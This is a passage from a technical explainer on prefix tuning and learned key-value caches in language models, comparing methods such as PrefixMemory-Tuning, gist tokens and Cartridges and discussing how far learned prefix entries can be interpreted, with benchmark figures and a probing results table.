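With more data, the method again beat LoRA. After 50,000 training examples, a 7-billion-parameter maths model scored 62.5% on one benchmark and 60.0% on another, compared with 23.9% and 47.5% with LoRA. The comparison did not include ordinary prefix tuning, so it doesn't show how much the method gained by moving the learned part out of the softmax.

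Wang and colleagues dispute the claim that prefix tuning fails because it can't change attention patterns. In their models, the patterns over the prompt's own tokens did change. This is compatible with Petrov and colleagues' proof, which allows changes in later layers. They also compared the internal vectors of a tuned Qwen2.5-3B with the original's, on a scale where 1 means the same structure. LoRA scored 0.998, PrefixMemory-Tuning 0.943 and prefix tuning 0.824, which fell to 0.796 with 64 positions. Of the three methods, prefix tuning changed the structure of the vectors most and also improved the model's performance least. This is consistent with learned entries crowding out the prompt, but the measurement can't show that crowding was the cause.

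### Entries that stand for a long text

The prefixes described so far represent a task, but gradient descent can also train entries to represent a document. An early version was gist tokens, which Mu, Li and Goodman introduced in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023). They put a few special tokens after an instruction and fine-tuned the model while blocking later tokens from attending to the instruction, so the model had to store whatever it would need in the special tokens' entries. This compressed prompts by up to 26 times with little loss of quality. After training, the model produces the entries for a new instruction in one pass, without a separate optimisation. The instructions were short, and a 2025 follow-up by Petrov, Sandler and colleagues, *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting*, found that quality dropped sharply on longer texts.

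*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) returns to prefix tuning and trains a separate block of keys and values for each document or collection. Training the block to predict the document's own next tokens did not work well enough. The researchers instead had a model write conversations about the document and trained the block to reproduce the answers the model gives when it can see the text:

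$$\min_Z\ \sum_{x}\sum_i D\Big(p(\cdot\mid c,\,x_{<i})\ \Big\|\ p_Z(\cdot\mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

Here $x$ is a conversation, $c$ is the part of the document it concerns, $Z$ is the trained block and $D$ is the KL divergence. The first distribution comes from the model with $c$ in its prompt, and the second from the same model with only $Z$. Each position provides a target probability for every token in the vocabulary, which is far more information than the single correct next token.

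The blocks matched the accuracy of keeping the whole text in the prompt while using 38.6 times less memory. At that ratio, a 100,000-token document would take about 2,600 learned positions. Training is much slower than processing the text once, so it is worthwhile only when many questions concern the same document. Training also optimizes the block only for what the conversations cover, so a detail they omit may be lost even when the average score is high. *KVEraser*, described earlier, trains its adapter on a similar target.

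*Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026) avoids most of the training by fitting a smaller cache to the attention outputs of the full one. Once the keys of the smaller cache are chosen, the attention weights for a set of sample queries are known, and the head's output is a linear function of the values. Ordinary least squares then gives the values whose outputs come closest to the originals on those queries, though a good match on other queries isn't guaranteed.

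In both kinds of learned block, entries don't correspond to individual tokens, so if one sentence of the document changes, the software can't overwrite just that sentence's entries and has to train or fit the block again.

### Attempts to read learned entries

The simplest way to interpret a soft prompt is to replace each trained vector with the nearest word in the lookup table. Khashabi and colleagues tested this in *Prompt Waywardness* (2022) by training soft prompts to solve a task while forcing the nearest words to spell out an arbitrary text, such as the description of a different or even contradictory task. These prompts came within about 2% of the best soft prompt of the same length. Soft prompts for the same task can therefore have almost any nearest words, so readable nearest words are not good evidence of what an ordinary soft prompt does.

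Prefix entries are harder to interpret. Layers above the first have no table of words to compare a key or value with. Patchscopes and the logit lens both need a residual vector, and in models with full-size heads, usually no residual vector produces both a learned key and its value. Li and Liang found that starting training from the entries of real words helped, especially with little data. Words related to the task, such as "summarization", worked slightly better than unrelated ones such as "elephant". These results don't show what the entries contain after training.

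Researchers can learn more from a prefix's effect on the model. Petrov and colleagues plotted the attention output at the last input position of their four-task model. The points formed a separate cluster for each task with a prefix, but showed no grouping by task without one. This supports their account of the prefix as a selector, in a model small enough to inspect completely. In larger models, Wang and colleagues found that the changes caused by a prefix were concentrated in fewer directions than those caused by PrefixMemory-Tuning.

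A learned prefix can also serve as a probe of the model. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, trained prefixes that made GPT-2 label words and phrases, and compared them with an ordinary probe. They repeated the test on a GPT-2 with random weights, where a good probe should fail. They also used a made-up task in which they gave each distinct word a random tag.

| Task | Prefix, trained GPT-2 | Probe, trained GPT-2 | Prefix, random GPT-2 | Probe, random GPT-2 | Always the most common label |
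|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 94.3% | 94.0% | 13.1% | 47.9% | 12.6% |
| Type of named entity | 93.8% | 88.4% | 15.9% | 35.9% | 15.9% |
| Random tag for each word | 74.5% | 69.6% | 7.7% | 45.7% | 6.6% |

On the random model, the prefix learned little more than the most common label, while the probe learned a good deal from the training data alone. Hsu and Lai's proof that a random network can be prompted to compute almost anything applies to a one-layer network with a carefully constructed prompt, whereas this experiment used a 12-layer network and trained the prefix by gradient descent for one pass through the data.

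The last row shows that a successful prefix doesn't prove the model had already learned the task. GPT-2 can't have learned the random tags before the experiment, yet with the prefix the trained model gave the right tag about three quarters of the time. The prefix must have stored part of the mapping and used the model's knowledge of words to apply it. Li and colleagues accept that a prefix may learn a task on its own. The same may be true of Wu and Shomali's trained readers.

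A stronger test would treat a learned prefix like any other part of the cache, replacing one learned position, or one layer of it, with the average over prefixes trained for other tasks to see which behaviour disappears. Experimenters could also train several prefixes for the same task from different starting points. If these produce the same behaviour through different positions and layers, a description of any single entry would apply only to the training run it came from.
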